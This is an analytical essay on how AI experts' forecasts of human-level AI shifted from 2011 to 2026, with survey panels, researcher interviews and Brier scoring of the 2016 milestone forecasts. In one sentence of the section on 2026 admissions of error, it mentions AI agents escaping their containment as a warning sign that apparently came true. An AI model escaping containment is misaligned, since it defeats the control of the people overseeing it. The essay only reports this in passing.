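Surveying the same people twice can also measure a change in forecasts more precisely, depending on how consistent their answers are. If *n* people answer each survey, their dates have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between their first and second answers is ρ, then the standard error of the change in the average date is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*). For two separate groups, ρ is zero, so with 49 people in each group and a standard deviation of 40 years, the standard error is about eight years. If the same 49 people answer twice and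 ρ is 0.8, it falls to less than four years. Two separate groups would need 245 people each to match that precision.

If ρ is only 0.3, the standard error is almost seven years, little better than with separate groups. Since many of the 2016 respondents had no firm date in mind, the gain in precision may be small. The panel still has the advantage of keeping the same members.

Most comparisons between surveys don't follow the same researchers. The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions word for word, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of its roughly 740 respondents had also answered in 2016.

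### The 2019 panel

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier HLMI forecasts. Each of these 49 saw the 2016 definition again and answered the same form of the question as before.

The team also surveyed a new sample of authors from the same two conferences, and 289 of them gave HLMI forecasts. This group saw the easier 2019 definition.

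| Comparison | Definition | 2016 median date | 2019 median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 49 people | Every task, both times | 2062 | 2076 |
| The two full samples | Every task in 2016, more than 90% of tasks in 2019 | 2058 | 2060 |

The panel's date moved 14 years later, and its horizon grew from 46 years to 57. Three years passing without HLMI can't explain much of this. The 2016 survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, so the wait should have moved the median by no more than about two years.

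The change was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues compared the panel's two combined forecasts in several ways, and each time found that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. When they tested the two forms of the question separately, they got a *p*-value of 0.86 for people who named years and 0.03 for people who gave probabilities. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the second one 3% of the time. But with two tests, the probability that at least one would give such a low value by chance is about 6%, so the result is only a weak hint that some respondents had become more pessimistic.

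The panel was also small, with 49 people, or 3% of the researchers invited in 2016. Of the people who replied in 2019, 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. Researchers who had studied in Asia tended to expect HLMI much sooner, so having fewer of them on the panel may help explain why its 2016 date was four years later than the full sample's. This would distort the change between 2016 and 2019 only if the researchers who had studied in Asia had revised their forecasts differently from everyone else.

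The panel therefore can't show that researchers became more pessimistic, but it is evidence against a large shift toward earlier dates. So is the new sample. Its members were given a definition that was easier to meet and had seen three more years of progress, yet they gave almost the same date as the 2016 respondents. If the easier definition made their forecasts any earlier, they would have given a later date than the 2016 respondents under the original definition.

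### Milestones and new respondents

Forecasts of narrower achievements did move earlier, but only in the new sample. The new respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues compared. They expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059. Their date for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a difficult undergraduate mathematics contest, was 29 years earlier.

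These changes are more impressive because the 2019 standard was harder to meet. Respondents in 2016 forecast when a milestone would be feasible for a leading laboratory, while those in 2019 forecast when someone would achieve it and make it public. However, one test across all the milestones found a significant difference between the samples, but another did not.

The 41 returning respondents who gave milestone forecasts in both years showed no such optimism. Overall, their answers did not differ significantly, but among those who named years, the 2019 forecasts were somewhat longer (*p* = 0.041). The harder standard could account for that, since laboratories may not attempt something as soon as it becomes feasible.

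The panel results suggest that forecasts may have shifted between the two full samples because the new respondents were more optimistic than the people they replaced, rather than because researchers had watched language models improve and changed their minds about what AI would soon do. Fewer than ten people answered about any one milestone both times, so the panel is too small to show which explanation is right.

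The 2019 survey also helps explain how milestone dates could move by decades while the HLMI date barely moved. In the new sample, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of forecast, so respondents apparently did not treat the milestones as steps toward HLMI.

### Two researchers on either side of the breakthrough

Kruel published his 2011 and 2012 interviews under the interviewees' names, so readers can compare those answers with what the same people said later. Two of them discussed human-level AI again after deep learning had spread: Shane Legg of DeepMind and Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

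| Researcher | Year | Statement | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 | 16–19 years |
| Legg | 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | 17 years |
| Legg | 2025–26 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | 2–3 years |
| Littman | 2011–12 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2062 | About 50 years |
| Littman | 2017 | Human-level AI very far off, with many breakthroughs still needed | No date given |

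Legg's forecast is older than the table shows. He has traced it to 1999, and he told TIME he first made it more than two decades ago. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, gives a 90% confidence interval of 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011, he wrote that he was again leaving the forecast unchanged.

Although he is known for consistency, his stated uncertainty varied more than his central date, depending on how he expressed it. His 90% interval ended in 2036, which normally leaves a 5% chance of a later date. Yet in 2011 he told Kruel that human-level AI had a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, which leaves a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050.

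Keeping the same date can also require a large revision. Legg's answers to Kruel were 2018 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2028 for 50% and 2050 for 90%. If he spread the probability evenly between those dates, his forecast implied about a 38% chance by the end of 2025. Someone with that forecast who learned only that human-level AI had not arrived by then should have moved the median date to about 2038 and lowered the chance of arrival by 2028 to about 19%. To keep that chance at 50%, Legg needed evidence strong enough to roughly quadruple the odds of arrival by 2028.

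That calculation assumes he was still forecasting the same thing. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defined minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If "human-level" in 2011 meant something closer to full AGI, his date has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034. That would still be earlier than the 2038 implied by his old answers and the passage of time, so under either definition he has judged progress to be faster than he had reason to expect in 2011.

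AlexNet does not seem to have suddenly changed his view. According to *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, he began his 2009 discussion with computing power and predicted that machines capable of 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would be commonplace by 2020. A forecast based on hardware growth already assumes that someone will find a way to use the hardware, so AlexNet would have confirmed what he expected.

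Not all his expectations came true on time. In 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption pictures and control a robot arm, was a reasonable match, except that it did not process sound. It appeared in 2022, more than two years after his deadline.

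Littman's forecast shows that a researcher can give a precise date without much thought. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, he gave 2050 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2062 for 50% and 2112 for 90%. When a reader remarked on the jump from 10% to 50% in 12 years, he explained that the 2050 date was mostly a joke. He had extended a straight line through past improvements in algorithms for a famously hard logic problem, which implied that the problem would become easy in 2050. He also told Kruel that people can learn more from such surveys about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

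By 2017 Littman had worked with deep learning himself, and the experience had lowered his opinion of it. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports that he found the method more brittle than he had expected. The results he tried to replicate often depended on getting many settings just right. He did not think that deep networks and reinforcement learning could produce human-level AI without new ideas about how intelligence works.

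Because Littman gave no year in 2017, we can't say whether his 2062 date had changed. But he had become less optimistic about deep learning, while histories of the breakthrough might lead us to expect the opposite. Researchers who learn more about a new method also learn its faults. If many had similar experiences, some would have become more optimistic about human-level AI while others became less so, leaving the median about where it was.

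### Builders of deep learning

Legg expected human-level AI in the late 2020s more than a decade before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so his optimism can't be a result of the company's success. His record suggests that not everyone who built deep learning systems became optimistic by seeing the results before other researchers did.

People who expected AGI soon may also have been more likely to go into building it. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up how soon AGI might arrive to see how people reacted. Many found the idea "completely bonkers," he said, and he valued people who were comfortable with it. If he chose colleagues partly this way, DeepMind would have started with people whose forecasts were unusually early, even if none of them had changed their minds.

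The panel's members had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015, when deep learning was already widespread at both conferences. Not all of them specialized in deep learning, but they were much more familiar with it than the average AI researcher. As a group, they did not forecast earlier dates in 2019 than in 2016.

It is hard to tell whether other well-known figures changed their forecasts without a dated prediction from before the breakthrough as a baseline. Hinton spoke optimistically to Markoff in 2012 about making neural networks bigger and faster, but he did not say when they would match people. Russell answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's 2016 poll, but this was after AlexNet and he gave no definite date.

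### When the large revisions came

AlphaGo won in March 2016, shortly before the panel's first round, so researchers who revised their forecasts within weeks of the match would have done so before answering. Those who took longer should have forecast an earlier date in the 2019 round than in the first. The panel instead gave a later date, which is evidence against a delayed reaction to AlphaGo, at least among these 49 people. The period between the rounds also included the arrival of the first large language models in 2018 and 2019.

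The first large change in the surveys came between 2022 and 2023, when forecasts moved 13 years earlier, and it coincided with the arrival of ChatGPT. Each survey drew a fresh sample, so the results don't show how many individuals changed their minds.

The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls a similar order in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. He writes that the "first rumblings" came with AlphaGo, grew louder with language models and with agents that write code and reason, and peaked in the summer and fall of 2026. He does not mention the 2012 ImageNet result. His account is weaker evidence than the panel because he is recalling how events felt and does not say when he expected human-level AI at each stage.

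Revisions since then have gone in both directions. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) reports that forecast dates for transformative AI moved much earlier in early 2025, after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, the dates moved back, to later than they had been before those models. By November 2026, at least some forecasters had moved their dates earlier again. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a 35–65% chance on AI that matches or exceeds top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

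When forecasts swing like this, two statements from one person can mislead. A forecaster who spoke in early 2025 and again that December might seem to have become more pessimistic, and one who spoke in December 2025 and again in November 2026 more optimistic, even if both held the same views throughout.

Readers can also easily mistake a difference between two statistics for a change in the forecast. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old mode, the most likely date, with a newer median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the mode, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecaster has changed nothing. Legg's 2011 forecast had a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A reporter who quoted the mode one year and the mean the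 next would have found a three-year delay even though the forecast was the same.

### Admissions of error in 2026

Several people said publicly in 2026 that they had underestimated AI. Aaronson wrote his post in September, just after AI helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize. He recalled that in 2006 he and his skeptical colleagues would have named such a result and AI agents escaping their containment as warning signs that should make them reconsider. He concluded that he had been wrong and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

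His account of the mood in 2006 fits the pessimistic AI@50 poll from that year. But he reconstructed his view 20 years later, and people can misremember their past beliefs in ways that make a better story. He also admits to misjudging how much AI would matter, not to giving a date that proved wrong.

The other admissions concern shorter periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and found that his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that he had speculated about a revolution in his field but had not expected it so soon.

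Todd and Häggström already took advanced AI seriously, but recent progress still surprised them. Their statements show that important revisions were still taking place 14 years after AlexNet, but not how far either man moved his date for human-level AI, because neither statement gives dates from both before and after the surprise.

Todd also compared groups of forecasters over the same 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who expected much too little progress. AI experts expected somewhat too little, and AI company leaders expected slightly too much. The company leaders' forecasts were therefore better over that period, but this doesn't show that they had changed their minds earlier than anyone else, because they may have been optimistic all along, as Legg was.

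### Whose changes of mind get noticed

People who announce that they were wrong attract more attention than people who repeat what they said ten years ago. For example, the headline of Croxton's (2026) article for the news site Defense One, about experts who think superintelligence may arrive in 2027, begins *'I was seriously wrong'*. A collection of press quotations will therefore make changes of mind seem more common than they are, and in a year of rapid progress most of the changes it includes will be toward earlier dates.

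Tadepalli is among those who argue that others are revising their forecasts too quickly. He had largely endorsed findings about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but then wrote that he had grown less comfortable with that position. In his view, evidence that AI can automate AI research does not show that such research will lead to superintelligence, which might depend on data from other fields that AI can't easily collect.

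Selection also affects which steady forecasters get noticed. Legg's old prediction is famous partly because 2028 now looks plausible. Someone who predicted human-level AI by 2015 and never mentioned it again would be much harder to find, as would someone who still expects it in 2150. With dozens of forecasts from around 2012, a few were likely to look good by 2026 even if all the forecasters had been guessing.

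A fairer test would choose people from an old list without knowing what they said later. Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI* would be a good place to start, because it names the interviewees and gives the wording of his questions. Kruel asked Legg and Littman about "human-level" machine intelligence, but he asked later interviewees about the narrower criterion of scientific and technical work. A researcher could therefore ask each person their original question again and count every reply, including unchanged answers.

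## Scoring the 2016 forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check the 2016 respondents' dates for human-level AI. But the respondents also forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, and the median dates for 21 of them had passed by December 2026. The respondents were about right on how many milestones AI would reach but much worse at predicting which ones. They expected too much progress in games and far too little in mathematics.

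### The milestones and the Brier score

The milestones ranged from playing the mobile game Angry Birds to doing publishable research in mathematics. According to Grace and colleagues, each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random, and only 24 people answered about the video game StarCraft and 45 about the Putnam Competition. As with HLMI, some people named years and others gave probabilities.

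The forecasts are hard to score because respondents were asked to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no laboratory tried.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 60% forecast scores as follows:

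- (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens
- (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% earns 0.25. Exaggerating doesn't help on average. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% averages 0.24, while a forecast of 90% averages 0.33.

### Levermore's scoring in 2023

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities checked all 32 milestones against what AI developers had publicly shown. He compared the outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, because a task counted as feasible up to a year before anyone achieved it.

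He used the median answers from people who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. To turn these into probabilities, he took the highest percentage whose date had passed. For the high-school essay, the 10% date was two years after the survey and the 50% date was seven years after, so he scored the forecast as 10%. He also used 10% when the 10% date had not yet passed.

| Forecast chance after 5.5 years | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
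|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The respondents had expected about nine milestones to be feasible, by a rough estimate that allowed for chances between the three dates. Levermore judged that AI had reached ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

He then tested whether the respondents would have done better with different dates. Making every milestone take 1.5 times as long worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in his post), and making them all arrive 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29. Shifts of 1.2 times also worsened it, to 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. He concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate and that people who doubted their longer-range forecasts should trust them slightly more.

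His rounding made little difference to the results. If the probability instead rises in a straight line between the three dates, the respondents expected 9.2 milestones and scored 0.22. The comparison with shifted dates is less reliable. Applying his rounding rule to the published medians reproduces the score of 0.21 for the original dates, which is still the best score. But the margin is smaller, because the later dates score only 0.24 and the sooner ones 0.25.

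A score of 0.21 is also only slightly better than a guess made with no knowledge of AI. Someone who guessed that about nine of the 32 milestones would be feasible, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The respondents did have some idea of which tasks were easier, since shuffling their forecasts randomly among the milestones worsens the score to 0.27 on average. Levermore tried one such shuffle and got 0.31, which is worse than the average.

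### Disputed judgments and short horizons

Many of the outcomes were matters of opinion. Levermore's first version gave a score of 0.19, and he corrected it two days later after readers challenged him on two milestones. He had counted StarCraft as reached because DeepMind's program ranked among the top players. But it had beaten one of the strongest professionals only when that professional played under heavy restrictions, so Levermore changed it to "not reached". He also decided that ChatGPT could explain a machine's moves in computer games well enough to count. Only this second change affected the score, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is reached.

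One changed verdict therefore moved the average by 0.025, about as much as making every milestone arrive 1.2 times sooner. Other verdicts were just as close. The Python milestone required a system to write a simple algorithm such as quicksort when "given only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. OpenAI's Codex could do this, but it had trained on public code that included quicksort. Levermore counted the milestone as reached because he took "given" to refer to what the system receives after training. He counted translation as not reached, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could translate web pages better than AI.

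Levermore also warned that accuracy over five years may be a poor guide to accuracy over forty. He had found no evidence either way on whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long range. The milestones couldn't provide any in 2023, because it was still too early to learn much from those with the latest dates. Two of those, both in mathematics, have since provided some evidence.

### The Putnam Competition

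The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within 33.8 years, by about 2050. Those who named years thought it would take 15 years, until 2031, for AI to reach even a 10% chance of doing so.

These dates looked reasonable for most of the following decade. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) examined 576 AI-written solutions to 96 problems in the style of the Putnam competition. The top models scored high on these problems but notably lower on the real 2024 exam.

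The next exam took place on December 6, 2025. *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a system from the company Axiom Math solved eight of the 12 problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Each problem is worth ten points, so eight solutions would earn 80. The best of 4,329 students scored 110, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* from the MAA, which runs the contest. The system was behind the best student when the exam ended and ahead a few days later. The survey's wording set no time limit, but someone could fairly argue that matching the best entrants means keeping to their six hours. That would delay the milestone by months at most, since by the summer of 2026 AI was solving problems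 that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Either way, AI reached the milestone about 24 years before the median date.

### Publishable research in mathematics

The research milestone had the latest forecast date of all 32, with a 50% chance of being met within 43.4 years, or by 2059. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". AI met most of this description in 2026.

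The quality of the theorems is the easiest part to settle. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI writes that by July AI had made significant autonomous contributions to research, and gives the unit distance problem in geometry as an example. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. AI then helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November.

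Whether AI does this routinely depends on the success rate. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyzed them a few days later. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most mathematicians would be delighted to solve 9% of the open problems they tried. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

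The models also improved quickly. In June, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level questions in a test described by Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Mathematicians wrote those questions to test AI, whereas many of the October problems had been open for years.

OpenAI told Dent that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). That is autonomous by any ordinary standard. The most celebrated results are weaker evidence of autonomy. Leech and colleagues note that the best-known one, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure.

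The proof of the full hypothesis had even more human involvement. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose a simpler setting to start from and guided the search, while Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The hundreds of less famous October results deserve more weight in scoring the milestone.

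The remaining requirement is that AI generate the theorems, and the evidence for this is incomplete. OpenAI gave its model the October problems. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. But they expect mathematicians to remain necessary for formulating questions and deciding which ones matter, at least until AI becomes better at that too.

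However, a hard proof usually requires new intermediate theorems. The October step toward the Riemann hypothesis, for example, included a new sieve, a technique for counting primes. A model that can invent such results can generate theorems in some sense, though perhaps not ones that a top journal would publish on their own. The survey also asked only whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried. By that test, the whole milestone was probably feasible by late 2026, but AI has demonstrated only the proving. Even if AI takes another ten years to learn to choose good theorems, it will have met the full definition more than 20 years earlier than forecast.

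### The record in December 2026

The table shows 13 of the milestones, with the number of years the combined forecast gave for a 50% chance of reaching each one. The last firm verdict on the games, the robot tasks and the best-selling book dates from February 2023. Some of these may have been reached since, so their current status is marked as unclear.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Implied year | What happened | Source |
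|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 3 | 2019 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 2020 | Reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 6 | 2022 | Disputed in February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
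| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | 2024 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | Judged just short in February 2023; reached since | Levermore, for 2023 |
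| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | 2028 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Beat the best Go players after training on as few games | 17.6 | 2034 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | 2049 | Not by February 2023; unclear since | Levermore |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 2050 | Reached in December 2025, with extra time | Zhao; MAA |
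| Do publishable mathematics research | 43.4 | 2059 | Proofs in 2026; unclear whether AI can choose the theorems | Leech and colleagues; Dent |

The essay milestone was already close in early 2023. Soon after Levermore published his verdict, readers pointed to an essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot that seemed good enough. Chatbots have since improved so much that the grade is no longer in doubt. The question also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text.

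The bestseller is harder to judge. A book's sales depend on its author's fame and its publisher's marketing as well as its quality, so AI might write one that is good enough without anyone being able to show it. (*Forecasting AI Progress*, which combined the 2016 answers differently, put the median date at 2059 instead of 2049.)

A second set of forecasts came due in mid-2026. Respondents who gave probabilities had estimated the chance that each milestone would be feasible within ten years, and the medians published by AI Impacts add up to 12.9 milestones. At least 12 were feasible by mid-2026: the ten that Levermore counted, the essay and the Putnam Competition. The true number is probably higher because some of the other 20 may have been reached after February 2023.

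The total again looks about right, but some of the individual forecasts were far off. Respondents gave the Putnam milestone a 5% chance within ten years, which earns a Brier score of 0.90, and they gave the essay only 25%. Whatever happened with the 20 unclear milestones, the overall score can't be better than 0.19. If AI had reached none of them by mid-2026, the score would be 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

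### Which forecasts were too early and which too late?

Levermore noticed in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. In his data, ten of the 32 milestones involved playing a game or controlling a robot. Linear interpolation between the three forecast dates suggests that respondents expected about four of these ten to be feasible, but only poker was. They expected about five of the other 22 to be feasible, and nine were.

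If the ten game and robot milestones were independent, a count this low would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. They were not fully independent, and Levermore spotted the pattern only after seeing the results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Still, the largest single miss, Angry Birds, fits the pattern. People who named years gave it a 90% chance within six years, and those who gave probabilities gave it a 90% chance within ten.

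Some of these misses may reflect what laboratories chose to work on. In 2016 games were a favorite test of AI, and AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol. Developers later put far more effort into language models, and few had a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. A leading laboratory might have succeeded easily if it had tried, which would make the forecast right even though no public result confirms it. This explanation is less plausible for folding laundry, since a robot that could do it as fast as a store employee would be worth a lot of money.

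By 2026, a milestone forecast for 2019 could have arrived early or late, but one forecast for 2050 could only have missed by arriving early. The long-range surprises seen so far would therefore all be early arrivals even if the errors were random, so the results don't establish that respondents put easy tasks too early and hard tasks too late.

A fairer test is to ask how many early arrivals respondents should have expected. Four milestones involving Go, a bestseller or mathematics had combined dates more than 15 years after 2016. Respondents gave the Go milestone a 10% chance of being feasible within ten years, the bestseller 1%, and the Putnam Competition and mathematics research 5% each. If the four were independent, these forecasts implied about a 20% chance that at least one would be feasible within ten years, and just over a 1% chance that at least two would be.

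The Putnam milestone alone is therefore only a mild surprise. If mathematics research was also feasible by mid-2026, as the results from August onward suggest, the surprise is much greater. But the two milestones depend on much the same abilities, so missing both is closer to one large error than to two separate ones. The respondents badly underestimated AI in mathematics, but the record does not yet show that they did so for every difficult intellectual task.

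### Why the 2023 score missed the largest errors

The score of 0.21 was correct, but it could not show how soon AI would succeed at mathematics. A Brier score only compares the probability given to each event with whether the event has happened by the day of scoring. In February 2023 AI could not match the best Putnam entrants, so Levermore's 10% forecast for that milestone scored an excellent 0.01. A forecaster who expected AI to succeed in 2026 would have received the same score as one who expected it in 2080, provided both gave it a 10% chance by the cutoff.

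The four milestones with the latest 10% dates were the two in mathematics, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language. Together they added 0.04 to the total score of 6.8, before averaging. Almost three-quarters of the total came from six milestones that AI had reached although respondents had given them a low chance, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

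Those six were an early sign of the same problem, since five of them involved language or code. But the count of milestones didn't reveal it, because too much optimism about games offset too much pessimism about language. Levermore's test couldn't reveal it either, because it shifted every date in the same direction, and earlier dates would have improved the forecasts for language but worsened those for games. Scoring each kind of task separately would have shown the difference in 2023, although the difference would have been easy to dismiss with only three robot milestones and two in mathematics.

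### The 10% dates for HLMI

Two of the surveys' early dates for HLMI have also passed without HLMI arriving under either survey's definition. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2022 for a 10% chance, and the combined forecast from the 2016 survey reached 10% in 2025.

HLMI's failure to arrive by a date respondents gave a 10% chance is hardly evidence against them, and it isn't much evidence in their favor either. That outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 1% by 2025 as under a forecast of 10%. The evidence against confident optimists is stronger, because the outcome was nine times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under one of 90%. The two dates also concern nearly the same event, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

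The 2025 date is also an average, so a few confident respondents can make it earlier. According to AI Impacts, the median answer was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2031 among respondents who named years, and only a 1% chance within ten years among those who gave probabilities. Most respondents' HLMI forecasts have therefore not yet had a real test.

The passing of these dates also doesn't show how close AI came to HLMI. HLMI would have failed to arrive by 2025 whether AI had stalled in 2016 or was a few years from matching people at everything. The milestones are more informative, but they support different conclusions. Respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematics research less than two years before HLMI. It did so three decades early, which suggests that their HLMI date was too late as well. However, HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive until they can also do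 physical ones such as folding laundry.

AI Impacts had also cautioned against treating the research milestone as the automation of a profession, because proving theorems is only one of a mathematician's many tasks. In 2016, the same respondents expected laundry-folding robots 38 years before AI mathematics research. If they were that wrong about the order, the date of any one milestone is a poor guide to when AI will reach them all.

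## Testing whether experts revised their forecasts enough

As far as the polls can show, researchers' forecasts of HLMI changed little between 2013 and 2016. That was a mistake only if progress in deep learning justified a larger change. One way to check is to estimate how much AlexNet should have changed a reasonable forecaster's estimate in 2013. Another is to look at later forecasts, because people who react too little to news tend to revise further in the same direction afterward.

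### How far AlexNet should have moved a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of a reasonable revision. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose a researcher in early 2013 gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that large enough neural networks will be sufficient for HLMI. She thinks HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2050 if they are and a 25% chance if they aren't. Her overall forecast is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 25% = 34%.

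She then decides that a result like AlexNet's was four times as likely if large networks are enough as if they are not. Her odds that they are enough rise from 1:4 (20%) to 1:1 (50%), and her forecast of HLMI by 2050 rises to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 25% = 47.5%.

All these numbers are invented, but they show that fairly modest evidence can move a median date a long way. If the yearly chance of HLMI arriving is constant within each of the two cases, her median date moves from about 2079 to about 2053. That 26-year move is slightly more than the largest shift toward earlier dates that would be consistent with the 2013 and 2016 polls.

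Other starting points give very different results:

| Chance that large networks are enough | How many times likelier the evidence is if they are | HLMI by 2050, before | HLMI by 2050, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 27% | 33% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 34% | 37% |
| 20% | 4 | 34% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 10 | 34% | 57% |
| 80% | 4 | 61% | 67% |

The skeptic in the first row and the believer in the last agree with the middle researcher about the strength of the evidence, yet each changes their estimate by only about six points. The skeptic still thinks large networks probably won't be enough, and the believer already expected them to succeed. A poll of a field made up of skeptics and believers like these would show little change, even if everyone had revised their estimate correctly.

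### Was AlexNet strong evidence?

The case for a small revision is that AlexNet performed only one perceptual task. Neural networks might learn to recognize photographs whether or not they could ever plan or reason, in which case the result hardly favors either hypothesis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this side in *The New Yorker* in November 2012, arguing that deep learning was only part of the problem of building intelligent machines and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences.

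Skeptics could also point to earlier successes in chess and expert systems, neither of which had led to anything near human-level AI. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, some of the field's founders believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules. One of them, R1, configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

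But this history supports caution less than it first appears to. Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products, and few experts after about 1973 spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. A forecaster in 2013 therefore had only one clear period of misplaced excitement about human-level AI to learn from, which is too few to establish a cycle. Researchers who had learned from that period may also have become too cautious.

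The case for a large revision is that deep learning was a general method that seemed likely to improve with more computing power, as Hinton had told Markoff. Its success at image recognition, speech recognition and drug discovery would have been unlikely if it suited only one kind of problem.

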